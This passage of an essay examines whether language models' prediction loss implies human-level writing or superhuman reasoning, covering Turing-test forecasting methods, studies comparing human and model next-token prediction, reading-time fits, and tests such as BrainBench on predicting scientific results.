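| 200 tokens (an abstract) | 0.0088 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 tokens (a page or two) | 0.0018 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 tokens (a paper) | 0.00018 | 0.0088 |
| 100,000 tokens (a book) | 0.000018 | 0.00088 |

Even the slower judge's figure for a paper, 0.0088 nats, is about a fourteenth of the difference between the two published estimates of the fitted floor, so we couldn't tell from a model's loss whether it had come that close to the floor.

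### What passing would show

Barnett's *A proposed method for forecasting AI* assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence", because a judge could identify the model by any defects in its work that a human expert's work doesn't have. The converse doesn't hold, since a program can be excellent at Go and still play in a recognisably inhuman way. Copying human scientists almost perfectly may be a needlessly hard way to become good at science, so the method gives an upper bound on how much training a model needs. Epoch AI calls this a "soft" upper bound in the interactive version of the forecast.

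The method doesn't give a loss at which superhuman computation becomes necessary. Human work is the standard, so titotal's imagined predictor of Magnus Carlsen could pass indefinitely without playing better chess than Carlsen. A model can also pass by writing something a person might have written, while Yudkowsky's argument is about the harder task of predicting what a particular person did write.

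For an ideal judge, the assumption about competence agrees with the threshold derived in the last section. A defect that adds 1.76 nats to a model's loss over a 10,000-token paper has a threshold of 0.00018 nats per token, so a model with a smaller gap can't have the whole defect. But the gap allowed for the slower judge adds up to 88 nats per paper. A model with that gap could leave out something as important as the key step of an argument, as long as the judge overlooked the omission.

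Assuming a slower judge therefore lowers the estimate of how much training a model needs to pass, but it also weakens the reason to think that passing shows competence. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* shows how much the assumption changes the results of Epoch's model, which estimates when developers will be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. The model gives earlier dates if people are worse at recognising machine writing. Its median date was 2033 with a slowdown factor of roughly 7 to 430, 2039 with a range of 5 to 100, and 2076 with a range of 2 to 5.

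### Are human judges just slower?

Epoch took its slowdown factor from a poll of its own staff, which gave a median of 53 and a range of about 10 to 290 between the 15th and 85th percentiles. In *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Nuño Sempere called the method elegant and recommended publishing it, but found this part irritating. Sempere pointed out that judges who knew they were updating too slowly could correct for it, and that people probably also misread some evidence for the machine as evidence for the human, or the reverse.

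The first objection is correct for the simplest version of the model. When a judge who gives every piece of evidence a fiftieth of its proper weight reports 90 percent confidence, the evidence actually supports odds of 9⁵⁰ to 1. Such a judge would practically never be wrong and would soon learn to stop earlier. Barnett and Besiroglu also offered a version that avoids this problem and gives the same average number of tokens. In it, the judge weighs a random fiftieth of the evidence correctly and misses the rest. Neither version allows for evidence that the judge mistakes for support for the wrong answer.

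They proposed an experiment to measure the factor. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90 percent sure whether a person or a model had written it. They would be rewarded for speed and for being right about 90 percent of the time. Yuxi Liu, who explained the method in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (2024), pointed out that calculating how fast an ideal judge would be requires knowing how likely a person was to write each text, which nobody knows. Liu suggested having volunteers distinguish two language models instead, since the probabilities they assign to text are known.

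Liu also made a rough estimate from "Human or Not?", a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. Players were right 60 to 70 percent of the time after seeing, by Liu's count, 30 to 50 tokens. Liu converted this to 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. Dividing GPT-4's estimated gap of 0.14 nats by these figures gives a slowdown factor of 5 to 14. However, Liu didn't subtract the evidence that misled the players who guessed wrong. If we subtract it, as in the calculation of the 1.76 nats, the range becomes roughly 12 to 86.

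*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticises the game's strict turn-taking and its limits on the length and timing of messages, which hid weaknesses that might have appeared in a freer conversation.

Later experiments make it doubtful that there is a constant factor to measure. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people chat for five minutes with a human and a model at the same time, then choose which was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, the judges chose it as the human 73 percent of the time. A judge who is merely slow should still be right more than half the time, so these judges must have counted some evidence toward the wrong answer, as Sempere suspected. Without the persona, they chose GPT-4.5 only 36 percent of the time. The instructions didn't make the underlying network better at predicting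 text, so its loss can't explain the difference. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen thinks that the models succeeded by making humanlike mistakes and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence.

Judges also differ enormously from one another. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, showed people non-fiction articles of fewer than 1,000 words, half of them written by models. Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing identified 57 percent of GPT-4o's articles, but also flagged about 52 percent of the human ones. Five people who often used the models for writing identified 93 percent and flagged only about 4 percent of the human ones. By the measure used above, the second group got about 2.5 nats of evidence from an article and the first about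 0.005, a factor of 500. (The smaller figure rests on 240 judgements and could easily be zero.)

The majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong on only one of 300 articles, including some that a model had rewritten to avoid detection. Some of the articles came from OpenAI's o1-pro, one of the most capable models then available, so a model can write competently and still be easy to recognise. The five relied most on words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". But one of them, who put too much weight on signs of informality, caught only 17 percent of o1-pro's articles.

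Most people do no better than chance at telling model text from human text. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 participants, who couldn't reliably distinguish any of six models' texts from human writing, even when the model had only 7 billion parameters. If everyone had the same slowdown factor, small models, with their larger gaps, should have been easier to detect. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), small open models were slightly easier to detect than OpenAI's, but the content mattered more. Participants recognised 58.6 percent of the models' fake news as machine-written, but only 44.6 percent of their truthful news. Training people to detect model text doesn't seem to help much. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports accuracy of only about 55 percent after training.

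We can learn little about loss from these results. Most of the models were chatbots, which developers had trained to do more than predict text. In three of their five experiments, Russell and colleagues also had the model choose its most likely token at every step. Even a perfect predictor would be easy to recognise if it wrote this way, because people often don't use the most likely word.

### The judge reads a different text

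A model's loss measures how well it predicts what people wrote, but the judge also has to read what the model writes. On the model's own text, evidence builds up at a rate of Σ q log (q/p), which can differ from the rate on human text. Liu acknowledges this and assumes the two rates are about equal when the model is close to human.

A model might be perfect except that one token in every hundred is an odd word, which a person would write there only once in a million times. The 1 percent of probability it gives to odd words raises its loss on human text by about 0.01 nats per token. At that rate, the formula gives about 175 tokens as the amount an ideal judge needs. On the model's own text, each odd word provides 9.2 nats of evidence, and the average rate is 0.08 nats per token. The formula now gives 21 tokens, but the true average is about 89 because the judge usually has to wait for an odd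 word to appear.

Sempere objected to the formula's assumption that judges stop at almost exactly the confidence they were aiming for, citing occasional giveaways like these as a case where it fails. The resulting errors are modest for an ideal judge but matter more for people, because a reader who knows the odd words can be nearly as fast as the ideal judge, while one who doesn't may never notice anything.

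Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give a firmer connection between loss and detection. Suppose a judge reads a human-written beginning followed by k tokens, which come either from the model or from the original text. The judge's *advantage* is the difference between how often the judge says "machine" in the two cases. It can't exceed

√(k × d/2)

where d is again the divergence on human text. A low enough loss therefore does guarantee that the model's own writing will pass. But it has to be extremely low. To guarantee that no judge can be right more than 55 percent of the time about 10,000 tokens, d must be no more than 0.000002 nats.

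Their main theorem doesn't require the model to be near the entropy of the text. If a judge can recognise a model's writing, we can use that judge to improve the model by lowering the probability of continuations the judge would flag, which also lowers the loss. So if a slightly larger network, trained to the lowest loss possible at its size, predicts hardly any better than the smaller one, no judge up to a certain size can recognise the smaller one's text. An improvement of less than 0.0000025 nats per token is small enough to rule out a judge who reads 1,000 tokens and is right 55 percent of the time.

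The theorem applies to recurrent networks, an older design than today's language models, and it lets the network run for a time that grows exponentially with k, which would be long enough to factor large numbers by trying every possibility. Cao and Vempala point out that real language models will fail on lists of prime factors once the numbers are large enough, if factoring is as hard as most experts believe. A judge can catch these failures by multiplying the factors. To pass as human on such text, a model would need an ability that the text's author didn't need, but only if the judge reads that kind of text and checks it.

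### The cost of a convincing paper

Liu used the Direct Approach to estimate what it would cost to reach human-level research by scaling up GPT-4. Under the 2022 scaling law, 100 times as much computation only doubles the length of text that passes as human. With a slowdown factor of 10 and a judge who decides at odds of 10 to 1, GPT-4's text would pass for about 170 tokens, or 150 words. A typical scientific paper has about 4,000 words, 27 times as many, so passing at that length would take about two billion times the computation. Assuming that GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, Liu estimated the cost at about 200 years of world GDP. He concluded that the first human-level AI would almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT.

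The estimate depends heavily on the scaling law. If we keep Liu's other assumptions but use the constants from the 2024 refit, the paper requires about 7 million times GPT-4's computation, and the cost falls from 200 years of world GDP to about eight months. Convergence Analysis made the same substitution in a version of Epoch's forecast, and the median computation needed for transformative AI fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ operations. With either set of constants, these calculations extend the law far beyond what researchers have tested.

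A law fitted to general web text also may not apply to science. A commenter on Barnett's post suggested that developers may already have trained on nearly all the available papers, so more text on other subjects could keep lowering the average loss without improving a model's science. Another objected that important new papers go beyond everything before them, so the method may only measure how well a model can rehash what is known. Barnett replied that GPT-3.5 could already write original poems, and that he was trying to estimate how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long texts. Others noted that research requires experiments, and that a paper may be much shorter than the thinking behind it. Barnett agreed that science takes more than thinking well, and had expected from the start that the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting.

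By late 2026, AI systems had proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, and training them had cost far less than a year of world GDP. This doesn't contradict Liu, who used "a scaled-up GPT" to mean a model trained only to predict lightly filtered text. Current systems aren't trained that way. But their results suggest that the upper bound is far too high to indicate when models will be able to do research. Liu treated peer review as a test of whether a paper could pass as human, whereas a referee mainly needs to know whether the paper is right. A proof can be new and correct even if readers can tell from the first paragraph that a machine wrote it.

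## Models already predict text better than people do

A model can predict text better than people do long before its own writing would pass as human. GPT-2 wrote less coherently than an ordinary person but predicted the next token at least about as well. The most direct evidence comes from *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), which used two online games to compare people with models at the task developers train base models to do.

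### Guessing the next token

In one game, the player went through a random passage from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, one token at a time. The player guessed the most likely next token, saw the correct one, and then guessed the one after it. Sixty people were paid $30 an hour to play, and they made 18,530 guesses in total. They were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that ran the study, and members of a Facebook group called Bountied Rationality.

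| Player | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| All 60 people | 29% |
| The 38 people who made at least 50 guesses | 30% |
| The 7 people who made more than 500 guesses | 26–32% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 56% |

GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, also did better than every player. In an earlier online post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, the researchers reported only 49 percent accuracy for GPT-3, and one player, who made just 70 guesses, beat a different model with 125 million parameters. GPT-3 was far ahead of people in both sets of results.

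Tokens made the game harder for people, who don't know how a model's vocabulary splits words. The website stopped players from entering anything that wasn't a token, but it didn't show them where a word would break. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, which made up 62 percent of the text, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. It may have shrunk because the splitting no longer confused players, or because leaving out the other tokens removed many rare names, which models know much better than people do.

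The models could have had an unfair advantage if they had seen the test pages in training. To check, the researchers tested GPT-Neo-125M on text from its training collection and on text held out from the same collection. Its accuracy was 48.1 percent on the training text and 48.3 percent on the held-out text, so memorised pages probably don't explain its lead.

### Estimating a person's perplexity

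Training rewards a predictor for giving high probability to the right token, but counting correct guesses ignores that probability. The researchers therefore also wanted to measure people's perplexity (2 raised to the average loss in bits). Nobody can state probabilities for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so in the other game people made comparisons instead.

The player read up to 120 tokens of a web page and saw two candidates for the next one. One was the real token and the other came from GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters. The player chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1 to 99 percent, that a particular candidate was the real one. Choosing 80 percent means judging that candidate four times as likely as the other. Such ratios are enough to work out the probability the player gives to the real token, y, because all the probabilities must add up to 1:

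h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x)/h(y)]

Here h is the player's probability, and the sum includes every token x in the vocabulary, including the real token y. Suppose there were only three tokens, and the player thought one alternative was twice as likely as the real token and the other was half as likely. The player's probability for the real token would be 1/(1 + 2 + 0.5), or about 29 percent.

Covering the full vocabulary would take about 50,000 comparisons for a single prediction, so the researchers asked about roughly ten alternatives, drawn at random according to GPT-2 Small's probabilities. They divided each ratio by the probability of drawing that alternative, which gave unlikely draws more weight to account for the many unlikely tokens that were not drawn.

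Knowing where the alternatives came from could distort the answers. A player who thought GPT-2 Small's tokens were indistinguishable from real ones should answer 50 percent every time, which would not show how likely the player found each token. The researchers adjusted the scoring so that players did best by ignoring where the tokens came from and reporting how likely each one seemed in the text. Some players found this scoring hard to understand.

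Fifty-four people took part and made 1,640 usable comparisons, covering 120 predictions. Their estimated perplexity was higher than that of GPT-2 Small. In the first version of the paper, Shlegeris and colleagues also concluded that people did worse than a two-layer network they had trained as a minimal example. In the 2024 version, they concluded more cautiously that GPT-2 Large and GPT-Neo-1.3B consistently beat people, but that some people might beat GPT-2 Small or even GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice. One of the researchers wrote that the original results were slightly overstated, but remained confident that people would lose badly to the smallest base models anyone uses in practice.

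The method makes every predictor look better than it is, because with so few alternatives it usually misses the rare ones with very large ratios. In a test on a model very different from GPT-2 Small, the error was up to half a bit even with about 40 alternatives. The method could also make people look worse than they are, because the players may have had good expectations that they couldn't turn into accurate percentages. The researchers found that the gaps between people and models were much larger than half a bit, and that the ranking stayed the same when they left out random halves of the players. So the ranking is fairly reliable, at least for the larger models, but an exact figure for human perplexity wouldn't mean much.

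### Older figures that put people ahead

Judging by several widely quoted figures, people still seemed well ahead of GPT-3 before these games. In a 2020 presentation, Steve Omohundro reported a perplexity per word of 12 for people and 20.5 for GPT-3, which correspond to losses of 2.48 and 3.02 nats. The two figures came from different datasets, though Shlegeris and colleagues think this made little difference. They object mainly to how Xiaoyu Shen and colleagues arrived at the human figure in 2017.

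Shen and colleagues estimated human perplexity without asking anyone to predict a word. They had people rate sentences from 0, for clearly inhuman, to 3, for clearly human, and divided the number of 3s by the number of 0s to get a score. Then they fitted a cubic curve relating this score to perplexity for the language models they had, and extended it to the human score. The best of those models was a small network of an older design, so the human score lay far beyond the data, where a cubic curve can take almost any value.

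LAMBADA tests guessing single words that depend on a broad stretch of earlier text. OpenAI put human perplexity on it at 1 to 2, without citing a source, while GPT-3 scored 3.0 when given no examples. The human figure may have been an educated guess based on how LAMBADA's makers chose the passages, keeping those where independent readers had guessed the word correctly. That selection almost guarantees a low human perplexity, so the figure is not evidence of how well people predict ordinary web pages.

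One forum user guessed from figures like these that GPT-3's loss was about twice a person's. Under the scaling law of the time, halving that loss would have taken 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation, which the user thought might become affordable between 2027 and 2038. If the players' scores are even roughly right, models had reached human level at this task before GPT-3.

Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives another figure for human performance, about 0.7 bits per character. A reader couldn't find 0.7 on the page the essay linked to. That page listed estimates of the information in English text, from Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits up to more than 2, and the reader thought it very plausible that GPT-3 had already beaten people. Gwern replied that 0.7 was a judgement based on those estimates, rounded down. Gwern thought the studies underestimated people's ability because they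 used narrow kinds of writing, gave people little training and didn't test reasoning, and wouldn't have been shocked if the true figure were 0.6.

These complaints about the studies are reasonable, but the low numbers aren't human scores. The 0.6 is Shannon's lower bound on the entropy of English, and the 0.8 that Gwern also relied on is an estimate of that entropy. Using them as human scores assumes that people predict almost perfectly. Gwern's figure also looks much lower than GPT-3's loss of 1.73 only because it is in bits per character, while the loss is in nats per token. At 4.5 characters per token, the average in the Redwood study, GPT-3's loss is about 0.55 bits per character. The comparison is loose because the texts differed, but it puts GPT-3 ahead of people even on Gwern's figure.

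An earlier experiment is more consistent with the games. In 2022, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues reported that the pooled answers of 50 people were correct for 28 percent of the words in a podcast transcript, while GPT-2's predictions were correct for 36 percent. One transcript isn't representative of the internet, but the people and the model did the same task on the same text.

### Better predictors, poorer models of readers

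Researchers can study people's predictions by measuring reading speed instead of asking them to guess, because people read a word faster when they expect it. If a model's expectations resemble a reader's, the reader should slow down at the words where the model's loss is high. Psychologists have used this to test language models, and for years the models with the lowest average loss also best predicted reading times. Oh and Linzen report in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2026) that this relationship has completely reversed in studies since around 2022.

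In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2023) tested 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters, on two sets of reading data. In one, 181 people read ten stories, pressing a key to reveal each word. In the other, ten people read 67 newspaper editorials while equipment tracked their eyes. For each model, Oh and Schuler measured how much its losses improved a prediction of reading times that already accounted for factors such as word length and position in the sentence.

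In all three families and on both datasets, the smallest model improved the prediction of reading speed most, and larger ones did worse. The trend was statistically significant in five of the six cases. The largest models' errors were greatest at names, nouns and adjectives, which people read more slowly than predicted.

Oh and Linzen give the example of a sentence saying that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo. A large model has almost certainly learned this fact, but many readers never knew it or have forgotten it, so they slow down at the word "Tupelo". A typical English-speaking child has come across at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. Training a model on some biology and physics textbooks makes it better at predicting how people who know those subjects read, but training it on too much of this text makes it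 worse again.

Models also recall recent text far better than people do. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) showed 100 people short passages from spoken stories, each presented two to four times, and occasionally paused to ask for the next word. They gave the same passages to GPT-2 Small after adapting it to predict whole words.

On the first showing, the model was about as accurate as the people and tended to get the same words right, with a correlation of 0.87 on one passage. By the second showing, the model was nearly perfect, while the people had improved only modestly. The correlation on that passage fell to 0.24 on the second showing and 0.05 on the third. When Vaidya and colleagues altered one layer of the network so that it favoured recent words, its performance on repeated text became more like people's.

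The result for the first showing suggests that GPT-2 Small is close to human level at predicting whole words in everyday speech. This fits the narrower gap Shlegeris and colleagues found for whole-word tokens, and makes their revised conclusion more believable than their original one.

Reading times don't measure anyone's loss, and a model could fit them badly because its predictions are odd rather than better than people's. Superior prediction is the better explanation because the models' losses fall as the fit gets worse, and the mismatch is largest where knowledge helps prediction most. But Oh and Linzen call the evidence for their explanation preliminary, since most of it comes from ordinary texts, without controls for what readers knew or had to remember.

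### Whether the contest is fair

People who lose to a computer at Go have spent years on the game and are among the best of a great many players. A commenter on the original post pointed out that nobody has put nearly that much effort into predicting tokens. The researchers found that the seven players who spent roughly five hours on the prediction game did no better than the rest, and they knew that some of the players, who were colleagues, were trying hard. But five hours is far less practice than the Go players had. One person in the discussion guessed that even the best human players would do worse than GPT-3, but wasn't sure about GPT-2.

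Another commenter thought the games didn't measure the ability that matters. The commenter argued that the brain constantly predicts what it is about to see and hear, but a player can use those predictions only through deliberate judgement and a computer mouse. If GPT-3 had to play the same games by controlling a robot, without further training, it would do terribly, but that wouldn't show that it can't predict text. The commenter inferred that the brain's predictions must be about as good as the models' or better, because people were better at the time at reading, writing and mathematics, which a model learns by learning to predict.

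Others replied that people could be good at mathematics for reasons unrelated to predicting text. One argued that much of a model's loss depends on which of several equivalent wordings an author chose. That choice hardly matters in life, so the brain may never have learned to predict it. A person could then be much better than GPT-3 at anticipating what someone means, even if no part of their brain could match its loss. This argument applies Kulveit's principle of cognitive economy to people, and it seems right. The reading studies also weaken the objection, because they measure readers' expectations without a game, and readers still slow down at words that large models predict well.

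Models learn from far more text than people do. Oh and Schuler cite an estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 15 billion tokens, around 150 times the number of words a 12-year-old has met. With the same amount of text and practice, a person might well predict better than a model, but none of these studies tested this. Such a test would show how efficiently people and networks learn, but it wouldn't change what a finished model can do.

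Matthew Barnett, who was then studying when a model's writing would pass as human, objected to the researchers' phrase "wildly superhuman at language modeling". He argued that people want models that write well, and that a tennis robot wouldn't count as human-level just because it could predict a player's next muscle movement. The researchers answered that they meant to measure the task models train on, which they found interesting because a model could write much worse than a person and still predict better. A model can write coherently by finding one reasonable continuation, but to predict well it must give suitable probabilities to all of them, including variations in phrasing that don't affect the quality of the text.

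Barnett suggested comparing people and models over long passages. As another commenter replied, the loss on a passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so a model that predicts single tokens better than people do should also predict whole passages better. A test of how human the writing is would give a different result, but no machine could ever beat people on it.

Yudkowsky argued that predicting a text may require abilities its author lacks. GPT-2 shows that a predictor can also lack abilities that almost every author has.

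### Past people and far from the optimum

Shlegeris and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the open models on held-out pages of the Pile, the dataset used to train GPT-Neo. GPT-Neo-125M had a perplexity of about 29 (a loss of roughly 3.38 nats), and GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, had about 12.5 (roughly 2.52 nats). GPT-J's loss can't be below the entropy of the text, so GPT-Neo-125M must have been at least 0.85 nats above the unbounded optimum, allowing for some sampling error. GPT-Neo-125M still beat all 60 people at guessing tokens, even though that gap is several times the estimated gap between a model of Llama 3.1 405B's size and the fitted floor.

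Even if Christiano is right that models are nowhere near the optimum, that doesn't mean they are below human level. On this task, people are further from the optimum than many models are. The same results support the claim that training still rewards better prediction after a model has reached human ability. A small model had already beaten every player, and larger models kept improving well beyond that level, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the people who wrote the text set a ceiling.

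Networks about the size of GPT-2 matched or beat people at predicting text even though they reasoned poorly, so beating people at this task is not evidence of deep thought. A low loss can reflect very different advantages over a person, most of which don't involve reasoning.

*Superhuman breadth of knowledge* is the easiest advantage to see. If the next word is "Tupelo", and a reader gives it one chance in a thousand while a model gives it 90 percent, the reader's loss is 6.9 nats and the model's is about 0.1. The model's advantage here comes from training on more text and retaining more of it, not from better reasoning. Near-perfect recall of earlier pages gives the model a similar advantage when a minor character in a long novel reappears.

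A model can also predict better than a person without having any extra information, through *superhuman calibration*, meaning that its probabilities more closely match how often things happen. Suppose a person and a model have both narrowed the next word to two options and have the same evidence for the likelier one, which is correct 90 percent of the time. If the model assigns that word 90 percent and the person assigns it 99 percent, their average losses are 0.33 and 0.47 nats. The difference of 0.14 nats comes entirely from the person's overconfidence. The perplexity game is very sensitive to such mistakes, and Shlegeris and colleagues think they probably account for part of the players' high perplexity.

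*Superhuman reasoning* would mean drawing a conclusion that people couldn't draw from the same facts. Yudkowsky's strongest examples require this, and so does the overlooked pattern in the doctors' case histories. The reading studies come closest to testing it with sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. Readers stumble badly over such sentences, while large models show only mild difficulty, perhaps because they can keep several interpretations open at once. But people understand these sentences on a second look, so the models are at most faster. To test for reasoning beyond human ability, an experimenter would have to give people and models the same facts and the same amount of time, then score them only on words that depend on a difficult inference. Shlegeris and colleagues took their passages at random from the web, where few words depend on such inferences.

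## Whether current models compute things internally that their authors could not

A model can beat people at prediction by knowing more or by judging probabilities better, without working out anything they couldn't. To show superhuman internal computation, an experiment has to rule out these simpler explanations. The model must reach its answer inside the network, without writing out steps, and must not have memorized the answer during training. People like those who wrote the text must also fail at the same task under stated conditions, because what they can do depends on how much time they have and what they can look up.

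Base models are the best to test, because anything they can do must have come from predicting text. Most recent experiments use chatbots, whose successes could also come from their later training.

Researchers can test current models on several of Yudkowsky's examples, such as predicting the results of experiments, working out who is writing, and predicting text that took its author hours to write. His examples of large primes and hashes are too hard to be useful tests of these models.

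### Foreseeing the results of experiments

The best evidence comes from neuroscience. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called BrainBench, based on 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract with the same background and methods but a different result, such as activity in a brain region falling instead of rising. The task is to pick the real abstract.

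The researchers measured each model's perplexity on both versions and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, instead of asking it a question. The models therefore had no chance to reason in writing, and the test measured their ability to predict text, the task they were trained on.

The 15 models averaged 81.4 percent correct, compared with 63.4 percent for the 171 neuroscientists who took the test, who had ten years' experience on average. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item raised the human average to 66.2 percent. Base models did better than the chat versions of the same models, so later training doesn't explain the result.

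Luo and colleagues checked in several ways whether the models had memorised the abstracts. If a model predicts a passage easily but an ordinary compression program compresses it poorly, the model has probably seen the passage many times. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern and the BrainBench abstracts didn't. However, articles known to be in some models' training data didn't show it either, which weakens this check. The models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, even though the earlier ones were more likely to have appeared online in some form before training ended.

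A follow-up experiment gives a stronger reason to rule out memorisation. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) only on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. The model couldn't have seen the test abstracts, yet it scored 63 percent, about the same as the experts. A version with 774 million parameters scored higher than the experts.

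BrainBench therefore comes close to meeting the definition, but two features of the test limit what we can conclude. First, the experts answered about nine items each in an online study and weren't allowed to look anything up. They might do much better with several hours per abstract and access to the literature. Second, scientists write an abstract after they know the result, and they may choose the background sentences to lead up to it. A model could use these cues to choose the right answer without being able to predict what an experiment will show. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the changed result, so they were using the rest of the abstract, but they could have been using it either to predict the result or to pick up on these cues.

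The small network's score also suggests that the ability doesn't require deep reasoning, since a network of that size reasons poorly yet matched people who had spent years in the field. Luo and colleagues suspect that prediction in neuroscience depends on combining many weak, noisy signals from across the literature. If so, the models' advantage comes from training on far more papers than anyone could read. Their predictions still go beyond recalling stored facts, because the answers weren't in any of the papers. In that respect, the result resembles the pattern in the doctors' case histories.

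### How little the ability lowers the loss

We can estimate how much this advantage is worth to a predictor. Suppose the two versions of an abstract were the only possibilities, and suppose the models and the experts each gave their choice a probability equal to their average accuracy. The models would lose 0.48 nats per abstract and the experts 0.66. Over an abstract of 350 tokens, the difference of 0.18 nats comes to about 0.0005 nats per token. Abstracts like these are a tiny part of the training text, so the effect on the average loss would be far smaller still. (A real predictor has to choose among many possible results, so the true saving could be several times larger.)

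These models acquired this ability even though, by the threshold formula, a model with a much lower loss than any of theirs could still lack it.

Another experiment shows that loss and this ability are only loosely connected. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained GPT-2 networks of three sizes on the same neuroscience papers with every character in reverse order. At each size, the backward network had a higher perplexity than the one trained on ordinary text. But the backward networks did at least as well on BrainBench, and the largest of them beat the experts. The two kinds of network split text into different tokens, so their perplexities aren't strictly comparable. Still, if lower loss had produced the ability, the forward networks should have done better than the backward ones.

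### Results in other fields

Later tests have been less favourable to the models. For *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), specialists wrote 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all from papers published after March 2025. Some were multiple-choice, and others required a number or an explanation. Models were right on 14 to 26 percent and experts on about 20 percent, so the best models were only slightly ahead.

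The experts were much better than the models at knowing when they could trust their own predictions. They were right about 5 percent of the time on questions they thought nobody could answer without doing the experiment, and about 80 percent of the time on those they thought most predictable. The models were right about 20 percent of the time however predictable they rated the result. On BrainBench, however, models were more often right when the gap between the two perplexities was large. The difference may arise because Sehwag and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in words. Luo and colleagues warn that such answers can be less reliable than a model's probabilities, so a model may contain a good estimate that it doesn't report.

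Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models about 4,760 scientific advances. When asked which of four methods would lead to a given advance, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79 percent of the time. When asked whether the advance would happen by a certain date, all six models were correct close to 50 percent of the time, and always answering "no" would have been more accurate. For example, GPT-5.4 rated it unlikely that a new kind of drug would soon strengthen the painkilling effect of opioids in mice without worsening their side effects, but researchers reported exactly that. The date questions partly test how well a model forecasts what scientists will do, because whether a result appears by a given month depends on who is working on it and how quickly they publish.

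In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further to predict which of two AI research ideas would work better. They used 6,000 past comparisons and gave the model summaries of related papers, then tested it on comparisons involving ideas published after its original training data ended.

| Test | What the test-taker predicts | Models | Experts |
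|---|---|---|---|
| BrainBench | Which of two abstracts is real | 81.4% | 63.4% |
| SciPredict | The result of an experiment | 14–26% | About 20% |
| Wen and colleagues | Which of two AI research ideas works better | 64.4% | 48.9% |

The last comparison used only 45 pairs of ideas, with five experts voting on each. The model was right on 29 pairs and the experts' majority on 22. Counting only the expert who did best on each topic raises the human score to 27, two below the model's. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 did no better than guessing, and neither did OpenAI's more advanced o3. Predicting text hadn't given these models a usable ability to judge such pairs, though it may have given them the knowledge that the extra training drew on.

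Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* that GPT-4's forecasts for one large social science experiment correlated with the actual effects at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts. GPT-4 therefore did about as well as the experts, and it is a chatbot rather than a pure text predictor. The correlation for GPT-3.5 was only 0.07.

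Of these tests, only BrainBench shows base models clearly beating experts. Its task was also the easiest, since the models only had to choose between two finished texts.

### Working out who is writing

To give "mongo" a high probability, Yudkowsky's imagined mind has to infer who is speaking from a few words. Current models can infer a lot about a writer. For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues had language models read Reddit users' comments and guess details such as their location, age and income. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time, and the model worked far faster and more cheaply than a person.

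However, the researchers had established the right answers by reading the comments themselves, with the help of web searches, so the test could not show GPT-4 outdoing people. It shows that GPT-4 can quickly find answers that would take a patient investigator longer. GPT-4 is also a chatbot that could write out its reasoning.

Identifying a particular person is closer to Yudkowsky's example. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists a 2026 essay, *I Can Never Talk to an AI Anonymously Again*. According to its subtitle, an AI needs 150 words of text to identify who wrote them. One writer's experience can't show how often this works. It would also be much easier to identify someone whose published work is in the training data, because the model could match the new text to a style it had already stored.

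A convincing test would use a base model and new writing by people with different amounts of published text. Researchers would measure the probability the model gives to the writer's name immediately after each passage, and compare this with the guesses of readers who had studied the same earlier writing. They would also have to remove clues in the subject matter, since recognising someone's favourite topic takes much less inference than recognising how they think.

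### Predicting chess moves

In the exchange about chess, titotal predicted that a model trained on human games would learn to predict people without learning to play better than they do. One earlier experiment and several later ones largely support this.

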